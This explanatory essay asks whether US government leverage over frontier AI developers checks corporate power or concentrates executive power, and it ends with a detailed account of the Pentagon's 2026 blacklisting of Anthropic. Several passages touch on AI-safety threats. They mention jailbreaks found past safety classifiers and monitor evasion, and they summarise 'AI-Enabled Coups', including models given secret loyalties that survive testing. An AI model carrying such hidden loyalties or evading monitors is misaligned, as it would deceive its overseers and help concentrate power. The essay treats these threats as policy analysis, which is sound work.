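# Whether Government Leverage over AI Developers Checks Private Power or Concentrates It

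## How governments gain leverage over AI developers

Frontier AI developers build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their models can find flaws in software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, which interests armies and intelligence agencies as much as ordinary customers. Governments therefore want to use the models, know what they can do, and have some say over who else gets them. During 2026, the US government in particular gained much more leverage over these companies.

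A government has leverage over a company when it can get the company to do something because it can harm the company or withhold a benefit. Much of this leverage comes from law and money. Some is informational, meaning it comes from knowing the company's non-public safety information, such as test results, incidents or flaws in safeguards (the training and filters that keep a model from helping with, for instance, a cyberattack).

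### What developers know and outsiders do not

Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, notes that policymakers sometimes have to make decisions without any of this information. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that AI companies have over anyone who seeks evidence from them, including design documents, logs of how a system behaves in use, and the computing power and in-house tools needed to analyse this material. Even with a copy of a model, an agency that cannot run it at scale learns little.

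The gap is widest for models that a company uses internally, often to help build the next model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what developers could reveal about such models, including how long they run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tested a model's ability to fool the systems that monitor it. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's own account of these things. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a regulator with the legal right to request files cannot request them from a company it does not know the law covers.

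Charnock and colleagues would give the public a summary and send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside reviewers. There is good reason for this, since a full public description of a safeguard would help people get around it. But it also gives officials informational leverage, because they know facts about a company that its customers, its investors and the voters don't. Charnock and colleagues concede that a summary can limit the damage to a developer's public reputation, but regulators may still dislike what they read.

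### The levers

Several US federal bodies appear repeatedly below. The Department of Commerce licenses exports of sensitive technology. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, mainly for national security purposes. The Pentagon, formally the Department of Defense and now also called the Department of War, buys AI for the military. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law.

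A government's most obvious leverage over an AI developer comes from being a customer. It can stop buying and press others to stop as well. Axios reported in *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the Pentagon moved in February 2026 to cut off Anthropic and to force its own vendors to do the same.

Export licences reach further, because they affect a company's sales to everybody else. Under a 2018 statute, Commerce can send a company a non-public "is informed" letter that immediately imposes an export licence requirement on that company alone. The statute ties this power to activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a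 first step towards a public rule. The article describes the same statute as the most likely basis for the government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, an order of unprecedented breadth.

Governments can also influence who becomes a developer's customer. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that the administration was controlling which companies could use Anthropic's new models, and that OpenAI had agreed to let officials screen the users of its own.

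Governments also gain leverage from their influence over the resources developers need. Export rules can keep advanced chips from a foreign developer. At home, officials can speed up or delay data centres and the power lines that supply them. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that President Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with AI executives in September 2026 and backed more data centres on the same occasion. This doesn't prove that one was traded for the other, but a company waiting for a grid connection has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with officials who can help it get one.

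Investigations cost a company money before anyone has proved a violation, because lawyers must collect documents and executives must prepare testimony. Fines come after a violation is established, under statutes such as those in California, New York and the European Union. A company can plan for a fine because the statute normally sets a maximum, but there is no set limit on its losses if an order takes its main product off the market.

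Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed in an October 2026 interview that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

### How safety information reaches officials

Governments get some information from AI developers because statutes require it. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are a form of confidential reporting, in which developers give safety information to a government body but not to the public.

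Governments also gain leverage through pre-release access, which lets them examine a model before the company offers it to customers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that the public had never seen. Developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from NIST, the standards institute within the Commerce Department that houses CAISI. This testing has improved safety. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and its British counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Government testers found several ways past them, including universal jailbreaks (techniques that unlock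 a whole class of harmful behaviour), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. But the testing also meant that, for a while, officials knew exactly where those defences were weak.

The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) extended this kind of access. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough, using a classified test of their abilities in cyber operations. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that taking part may expose a company to more probing questions about its model's architecture, its training data and the results of its own attempts to break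 the model. Outsiders cannot easily judge the arrangement because the White House decided to share the details of its vetting framework only with selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

During an investigation, the FTC can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Officials may also get information from third parties. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the June 2026 export order followed a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models and also builds its own. Partners and rivals are often the only outsiders with the skill to find such flaws, but they may have a commercial interest in the outcome, so their tips need checking before anyone acts on them.

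The newest channel is still being built. In October 2026, a White House task force began work on a system through which developers would give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and the task force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, the official building the system, has also publicly endorsed export controls as a way to keep the companies in line.

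### A simple model of the bargaining

How does knowing about a flaw get a government anything? A toy model helps. It is purely illustrative, with made-up figures.

Suppose a government demands something that would cost a company an amount c. The company believes that if it refuses, there is a probability p that the government will impose a sanction, and that the sanction would cause a loss L. A company that cares only about expected money yields when

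c < p × L

Suppose the government could impose a loss (L) of $500 million on a company, and the company estimates the probability (p) that it will do so at 0.2. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company gives in to any demand that costs less than that and refuses the rest. Then the government receives a confidential report describing a damaging flaw in the company's safeguards. The report may not change L, but it gives officials a reason to act that they could defend to a judge or to Congress. The company therefore raises its estimate of p to 0.6, and the expected loss rises to $300 million. It would now agree to a demand costing $250 million, which it would have refused before the report.

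Courts can lower the figure. Say a court would reverse the sanction with probability 0.7, and that reversal would undo only half the loss because some customers have already left and will not come back. The expected loss from a sanction is then $500 million × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or $325 million, and multiplying by 0.6 gives $195 million. A company gets limited protection from a case it is sure to win if the ruling takes two years. If reversal were certain but still undid only half the loss, the figure would be $150 million, which is more than the government had before it saw the report. If a court acted fast enough to undo the whole loss, the figure would drop to $90 million, even with the chance of reversal still at 0.7.

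The inequality also assumes that complying removes the threat. If the company expects a 0.2 chance of the same sanction even after it complies, complying only lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.2, and the most the company would pay, leaving courts aside, is $200 million. A government therefore has more leverage when it can credibly promise not to punish companies that comply.

Actual figures for L are hard to find, but companies do worry about it. Anthropic told prospective investors that government actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Because p is a belief held by executives, an official can raise it just by talking, for example by saying, as Michael did, that the president would "act with urgency" if a real problem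 arose.

The inequality ignores whether the demand is a good one. Suppose an agency tells a company to fix a dangerous flaw, at a cost of $80 million, and another official tells it to stop criticising the government, when the company values its freedom to speak at $80 million too. If p × L is $100 million, the company yields to both. Anthropic evidently thinks something like the second case is possible. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's share-offering documents warn of "political backlash" and "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety. Lawyers fill such documents with every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that anyone has made such a demand. Either way, the size of a government's leverage does not show what the government uses it for, and neither does the number of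 sanctions, because a company that gives in quietly is never sanctioned.

Companies have leverage too. A government that relies on a company's model hurts itself when it punishes the company, so the company can lower its estimate of p. If dependence cut p from 0.6 to 0.3 in the example with the slow court, the $195 million would fall to $97.5 million. In April 2026 the White House was discussing using Anthropic's Mythos Preview across the federal government while the administration was still trying to blacklist the company, as Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Days later, Axios cited two sources who said the NSA was already using the model. Where developers share models voluntarily, they can also threaten to stop.

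Some argue that democracies need more leverage over frontier developers because these companies are acquiring capabilities that once belonged to states. Others argue that such leverage combines corporate and executive power in fewer hands.

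## Two arguments about state leverage

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the world will soon have to settle whether AI companies or governments are more powerful. TechRadar's *‘Find a way to work together’* reports that he thinks it should be governments, because elected officials and their appointees, not he or "the CEO of some other lab", should make the big decisions about national security. But a government consists of many offices, and it matters a lot which of them has the power. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* raises this problem in its headline.

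People who favour government leverage over frontier AI developers usually say that democracies need it to limit private power (the check argument). Opponents say that it gives that power to whichever officials hold the leverage (the concentration argument).

### The check argument

Its steps are:

1. Frontier AI developers are gaining state-like capabilities, meaning abilities that mainly governments used to have, such as large-scale cyber operations or surveillance.
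2. The public did not elect the people who run these companies and cannot remove them.
3. Neither markets nor the companies' own governance restrains them enough.
4. People with this kind of power should answer to someone whom the public can remove.
5. An elected government can restrain a company only if it has bargaining power over it, and can use that power well only if it knows what the company's systems can do.
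6. So elected governments should have leverage over frontier AI developers, including informational leverage.

Companies have had state-like capabilities before. By the nineteenth century, the British East India Company had a private army and a governance structure, and collected taxes (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*). AI developers have nothing like that, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that they have large data centres, frontier models, the greatest expertise in using those models and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic, for example, currently controls who may use Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software.

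Amodei ranks the actors who might misuse AI to seize or hold power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, then AI companies. He worries, for instance, that a company could use its product to manipulate its many users. An executive has little to gain from calling companies like his own a danger, so the admission is somewhat more credible, though ranking them fourth makes it easier to admit.

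Companies would still lose an open fight with a major state. Amodei notes that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that most of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. Singh and Reuel point out that a government can restrict a company's access to chips or cut it off from the electricity grid. But the check argument requires only that companies could do serious harm to outsiders before anyone stops them, which is much easier to believe than that they could rival a state.

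The fact that nobody elected these executives matters only if their companies' power is unusual and other restraints on it are weak. Nobody elected the head of Toyota either, and few people mind. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether markets and internal governance fall short.

Competition restrains companies in ways their customers care about, but it does less for everyone else and can make things worse for them. Anthropic runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and Amodei says they account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. A rival without them could charge less, and a customer with no interest in bioweapons gains little from paying extra. Amodei fears that companies will therefore drop such safeguards one after another, even if every company would prefer that all of them kept the safeguards.

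Amodei thinks ordinary internal governance is unlikely to be enough, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. Schneier and Sanders reach a similar view from an opposing position in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026). They observe that people who feared unrestrained corporate AI development founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and argue that market incentives then turned both into the sort of company the founders had feared. That seems a bit too strong, because Anthropic does pay for the classifiers, so its internal restraints have some effect. But as Amodei says, nothing requires a company to keep them.

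Rich companies can also weaken the restraints that governments place on them. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the Florentine banking family. A company spends some of its unusually large profits on political influence, which gets it favourable rules. Those rules protect its profits, which pay for more influence. One of his examples is the US copyright extension of 1998, which Disney lobbied for and which kept the early Mickey Mouse films out of the public domain for another 20 years.

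If Zingales is right, a government that waits until AI companies are rich enough to write their own rules may find that the officials with leverage over them no longer want to use it. AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that Zingales's treatment misses the possibility that governments could take de facto control of companies. This is not quite fair, because Zingales argues for a balance and warns that a state that is too strong will be tempted to expropriate firms, either formally or by taking most of what they earn. But the circle he describes starts with the company, and an official could also start one by threatening a company, using its help to stay in office and then threatening it again.

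### What Galbraith's theory supports

The check argument treats government leverage as a form of countervailing power, which is power that people build up to limit the power others already hold. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith introduced the term in *American Capitalism* (1952; chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith*, 2001). He wanted to explain why the few giant firms that dominated many American industries mostly did not exploit the people they dealt with, even though the firms rarely competed on price and standard theory predicted that they would. His answer was that the firms' power had led the people on the other side of the bargain to organise.

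Steel was his clearest case. As late as the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour stint every two weeks when the shift changed. The steel companies' power gave workers a reason to form a union, through which they could win a share of the companies' profits.

Large retailers put similar pressure on manufacturers. A manufacturer would plan its production around a chain store's orders, and the chain would keep it unsure whether they would continue. Galbraith thought the fear of losing the orders was usually enough, without the chain having to cancel them. A government gains in the same way when a company comes to think a sanction is more likely. Retailers could also start making the goods themselves, much as a government could build its own models.

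So Galbraith's account of how leverage works applies quite well to governments, though his reasons for thinking leverage benefits the public apply less well.

In Galbraith's theory, the people who checked power were those subject to it, such as workers and customers. According to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014), he wanted the state to help such groups gain strength and then leave the economy to private dealings. Bunk's *The Forgotten Economic Idea Democrats Need to Rediscover* quotes his prediction that American politics would increasingly divide over whether to support countervailing power, with liberals siding with those in "weak bargaining positions". Someone who took this theory seriously might strengthen AI companies' employees, business customers and insurers before giving officials more power.

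Chain stores also had a reason to pass their gains on to shoppers. It was easy to open a shop, so a chain that kept its prices high would lose customers to new rivals. The nearest equivalent pressure on a government is an election. But elections are years apart, and voters can't punish officials for misusing information that the voters don't know exists. This is a problem for any version of the check argument that relies on confidential reporting.

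Galbraith also thought that countervailing power fails when demand is very strong, because a seller with plenty of buyers does not have to give in to any one of them. An AI developer that cannot build data centres fast enough to serve its customers may not lose much if the Pentagon stops buying. But an order that stops the company from selling to anyone else gives the government leverage even in a boom.

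The argument's claim about information is easier to defend. A government without safety information can still make threats, but it is likely to punish safe companies and leave dangerous ones alone. Amodei wants transparency requirements first, and narrower laws once there is clearer evidence about particular risks. This is a good reason for officials to have safety information, but not for them to be the only outsiders who have it.

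Schneier and Sanders take the argument much further, proposing that the United States nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them. Public bodies like the national laboratories would take over research and product development, while local or regional utilities would run the computing, under strict rules on what they charge. Congress would provide oversight, as it does for a federal research portfolio that Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion. The plan is for companies that fail, and neither had failed by December 2026.

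Nationalisation would settle Altman's question in favour of governments. It would also leave no separate company that could refuse an order, which is what worries the other side. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to prevent abuse, but executive agencies would presumably run the labs day to day. Several commenters on Schneier's blog said they would not trust the current administration with the labs.

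### The concentration argument

The case against government leverage can grant nearly everything above about the dangers of private power. Its own steps are:

1. Leverage over AI developers usually belongs to the executive branch, and not to "the state" as a whole.
2. A company that cannot afford to refuse officials becomes their instrument, and does things for them that it would otherwise decline to do.
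3. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and the risk that those people would refuse has limited what rulers could do.
4. AI systems can increasingly do those people's work.
5. Courts and legislatures cannot fully make up for the loss, since they also depend on people to carry out their decisions.
6. So leverage over AI developers can help an executive escape the limits on its power.

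Political scientists would call this a form of executive aggrandizement, in which an elected executive weakens the courts, legislatures and other bodies that limit it. Companies could also cooperate willingly, in a fusion of corporate and state power where officials and companies serve each other's interests and neither limits the other.

The claim about the executive fits the US federal government well. The Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the NSA all answer to the president, who also issued the June 2026 order that set up the 30-day early access. The claim fits state law less well, because legislatures in California and New York wrote the statutes that require safety reports. A defender of the check argument can also reply that voters elect the president but not an AI company's chief executive. That is true, but voters elect a president to act within laws that Congress can change and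 courts can enforce, and an official who quietly gets a company to do something may avoid both Congress and the courts.

The evidence on whether companies can refuse the government is mixed, and a company can feel pressure without being threatened itself. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), Altman said that the government had not threatened OpenAI to get a deal with the Pentagon, but that its treatment of Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent". Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reports that he also worried a later dispute could lead the government to label OpenAI a supply-chain risk, as it had labelled Anthropic, and that he said OpenAI would fight if it had to. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) noted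 that the Anthropic dispute had raised the prospect of the government nationalising an AI lab, or at least coercing one to supply technology on its terms.

Amodei reported both kinds of evidence a month before the dispute came to a head. He said technology companies were reluctant to criticise the government because AI investment ties their financial interests to its political ones. He also said that people had warned Anthropic that speaking out could lead to unfavourable treatment, and that its valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking out. The rise shows that criticism didn't stop investors from valuing the company highly, but it provides little evidence of what would happen to a company that officials had decided to punish.

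### When rulers need fewer people

The most distinctive part of the concentration argument is about people who refuse orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal can also be much less dramatic, as when a clerk loses a file or a lawyer says an order needs another review.

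A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 people, and each has an independent 3% chance of blocking it. The chance that nobody blocks it is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. If AI does most of the work and only five people remain, the chance is 0.97 to the power of 5, or about 86%. Real people's decisions are not independent, because fear can make everyone comply and one public refusal can encourage many more. Still, if each person has some chance of stopping an order, removing most of them makes it more likely to succeed.

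Amodei makes the same point about autocracies, which need people to carry out their orders and are limited by how inhumane those people are willing to be. He fears having too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's help. He also thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record public conversations on a massive scale. Sorting through so much material used to be too hard, but AI could transcribe it and work out how loyal each citizen was. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, besides its informants, and a government with suitable models might do much of the same work with a small office.

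Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider the more extreme possibilities in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They think AI could help a small group seize power in several ways. A leader could have AI systems built to be personally loyal to them, then use those systems in the army and the civil service. Someone could give a model a secret loyalty that survives testing and stays in place as the model spreads through government. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

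Leverage affects each of these differently. A head of state who wants personally loyal AI systems needs developers to build them, and pressuring a developer is an obvious way to get them built. A government could gain exclusive access by taking a model and keeping it from others, though 30 days of early access before the model goes to other customers falls far short of that. Secret loyalties are harder to fit into the concentration argument, since the person best placed to insert one may be a senior figure at the company. A government that could inspect the training process might detect it. So *AI-Enabled Coups* also provides some of the best support for the check argument.

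Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, and Davidson and his co-authors reason about what future systems would make possible. As of late 2026, armies and police forces still consist mostly of people. AI can already replace far more of the people who read and analyse information than of those who make arrests, so surveillance is a much more immediate worry than robot soldiers.

### State and society growing together

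Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) offers a way to think about both arguments at once. It argues that countries need a capable state to become and stay free, because where the state is weak, people are at the mercy of private violence, local strongmen or oppressive customs. But a capable state will itself dominate people unless society is organised enough to resist it. Liberty therefore survives only in a "corridor" where state and society are roughly balanced. Because each keeps trying to gain on the other, both have to keep growing stronger for a country to stay there.

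On this view, more state leverage over AI companies becomes dangerous if courts, legislatures, journalists and voters do not also gain strength, but it is not bad in itself. Purely confidential reporting looks worrying by this standard because it strengthens officials but not the public. Adding a public summary would help a little.

Acemoglu and Robinson open with the Epic of Gilgamesh, in which a Mesopotamian king oppresses his city and the people appeal to the gods. The gods create Enkidu, a rival as strong as the king, to keep him in check. The two fight, but then become friends and go off on adventures together. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that people can't rely on one powerful party to restrain another on their behalf. The story describes fusion pretty well if the king is an AI company and Enkidu is the government.

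The corridor is hard to use for predictions because there is no agreed way to measure the strength of a state or a society. Observers can usually tell that a country has left the corridor only in hindsight.

### Replies from both sides

Defenders of the check argument reply that protecting AI companies from the executive also concentrates power. One reason to take this seriously, from Amodei's essay, is that each generation of AI can help build the next, so a developer with a small lead might turn it into a large one. The owners of that company could then have more power than any official, and voters could not remove them.

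The other side can answer that there are several frontier developers but only one federal executive. Developers compete and hire away each other's staff, and customers who dislike one can switch to another, but a president with leverage over all of them can push them all in the same direction. This answer is quite strong if there are five close rivals at the frontier, but very weak if one developer pulls far ahead.

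They can also say that companies should still face limits. A legislature can set rules in advance and courts can decide who has broken them, which would check the companies while giving the executive less discretion. This would also be slower, and AI companies can release several models in the time it takes Congress to pass a bill.

Another objection to both sides is that companies may welcome government leverage because it can shut out their rivals. This is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, because a few large firms care intensely about a rule while the millions of people who pay for it hardly notice.

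Capture could work in several ways. If the fixed costs of testing and reporting came to $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Large developers also have staff who talk to officials constantly, so officials may come to see risks as those developers do. Companies can also give officials damaging information about competitors, as Amazon did with Fable 5 before the June 2026 export order.

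Singh and Reuel reject the idea that states and AI companies can gain power only at each other's expense. They list ways states strengthen AI companies, including subsidies, protection from competition law, and priority access to chips and energy. They also list ways AI companies strengthen states, including surveillance tools, military systems and propaganda. A country could have all of these at once, which would strengthen both its government and its AI companies and weaken the people outside the arrangement. Singh and Reuel classify these relationships but don't measure how common each is, so their work shows that this outcome is possible without showing that it is likely.

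For the check argument, capture means that a government may have plenty of leverage and never use it. For the concentration argument, it means that company and government may be partners from the start, without any coercion. A company's support for a rule doesn't prove capture, though. Anthropic supports both transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China. The chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, so they probably help Anthropic's business, and they might also help national security. Better evidence of capture is who would benefit from the details of a rule, and whether officials apply it to the companies that asked for it.

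### Where the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about facts, specifically who in government actually holds the leverage and whether companies can refuse demands and survive. The concentration argument would be much weaker if a legislature set the limits and companies could get a quick hearing in court. If one official could quickly ruin a company, supporters of the check argument would have to explain why that official was safer than the company.

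But some of the disagreement is about values, and better evidence would not settle that part. One question is what an election entitles a government to. Altman told questioners that he did not believe unelected company leaders should have as much power as an elected government. Yet he also promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because doing so would violate the constitution. So even someone who defers to elected governments would refuse some of their requests. Semafor describes Anthropic as going further and seeing a moral duty to check the government when the two conflict. Both positions have some merit, because companies that always comply cannot check an abusive government, and companies that refuse whenever they disagree take a power that nobody gave them.

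People also differ over which mistake they would rather risk. Those who mainly fear a catastrophe from a badly secured model will accept a lot of executive discretion to prevent it, while those who mainly fear a government that no one can remove will accept slower action on safety. Amodei wants to guard against both. He compares democratic governments that have powerful AI to an immune system, which keeps the body alive but can also attack it.

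The factual questions can at least be put to actual cases. These observations would favour one side or the other:

| Question | Favours the check argument | Favours the concentration argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Officials act within limits set by a legislature, and a separate body can overrule them | The president or an appointee decides alone, under broad or secret powers |
| What prompts the action? | A safety problem that independent experts can confirm | Criticism of the government, or a refusal to supply something |
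| What do officials want? | A remedy that fits the problem, after which the pressure ends | Concessions that have little to do with the stated problem |
| Can the company refuse? | It can refuse, stay in business and get a prompt ruling | It gives in before a court can act, or wins after losing its customers |
| How do rivals fare? | Officials treat similar models alike | Friendly companies get exemptions, or help to write the rules |
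| What happens to the safety information? | Officials use it to get flaws fixed, and outsiders can later check what they did | Officials keep it to themselves and use it as a threat |

No single observation is decisive. Officials can have both a sound safety reason and a political grudge, and a company may call any order it dislikes political. It is usually hardest to establish what would have happened otherwise. If a company improves its safeguards after sending officials a confidential report, it may have been planning to do so anyway.

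Companies that give in quietly rarely make the news, so public cases will also tend to overstate how often companies resist and understate both abuses and safety fixes that happen quietly. An official's good behavior is limited evidence against the concentration argument, which is about what a power makes possible, because the next person to hold the office will have the same power.

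## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began as a negotiation over two contract clauses. Within months, officials were trying to cut the company off from the whole federal government and from every business that sells to the military. Two federal courts have since disagreed in their rulings on the officials' actions.

### From a contract to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign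 intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

These limits existed only in writing. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do and has no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth then required similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told Pentagon negotiator Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Meanwhile,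 he made the same case in his January essay and a newspaper interview.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president make companies put national defence orders first, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the Pentagon needed a supplier that the first would label too dangerous to buy from.

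Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was ordering the designation and that nobody who did business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

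Late that Friday, Altman announced that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gives Pentagon AI Model Access After Anthropic Dustup* (2026) reports that he said the agreement reflected OpenAI's own principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and keep humans responsible for the use of force. Those principles sound much like the two limits that had just got Anthropic banned. If OpenAI's terms bind the Pentagon, officials punished one company for limits they accepted from its rival. But the terms may only repeat what the law already forbids, in which case officials treated the two companies consistently and OpenAI gave up limits that Anthropic insisted on. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract.

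### What the designation does

Congress created the supply-chain-risk label for suppliers who might secretly tamper with military technology, for instance by hiding malicious code in a router. The Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters dated 3 March, each relying on a different statute. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained to contractors, the two statutes have separate review processes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It challenged the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code before Lin in San Francisco, and the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

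Section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work or commanding troops. That includes products that reach those systems through a contractor. But the statute gives the secretary no power over civilian agencies, and he cannot use it to stop a defence contractor from running its own payroll on Claude. Hegseth's post went much further, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised his ban on commercial activity.

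The ban still worked for a while. Lin's August ruling records that law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their ties to Anthropic, and that more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to weapons. A contractor might have suspected that the ban was illegal, but acting on that suspicion would have put its Pentagon business at risk. Even if the contractor was right, the Pentagon could have quietly declined to give it another contract.

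Before the Pentagon uses section 3252, the secretary must also determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which ones he considered. The Pentagon's own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any alternatives, and the risk assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. It was four pages long and dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result.

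### Lin's two rulings

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which suspended the ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026), she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could legally treat an American company as a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. But Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch suppliers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay.

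She issued her final ruling on 27 August. To win its First Amendment retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still have defeated the claim by proving that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

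Officials themselves had supplied much of the evidence of motive. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company during the two years the same limits were in force. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letters, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and told him "we are very close here". By April the White House was discussing how the government could use Mythos.

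The government's technical case also failed. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests every new model before using it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin pointed out that many software suppliers could try something similar, so this risk didn't explain why the Pentagon had singled out Anthropic.

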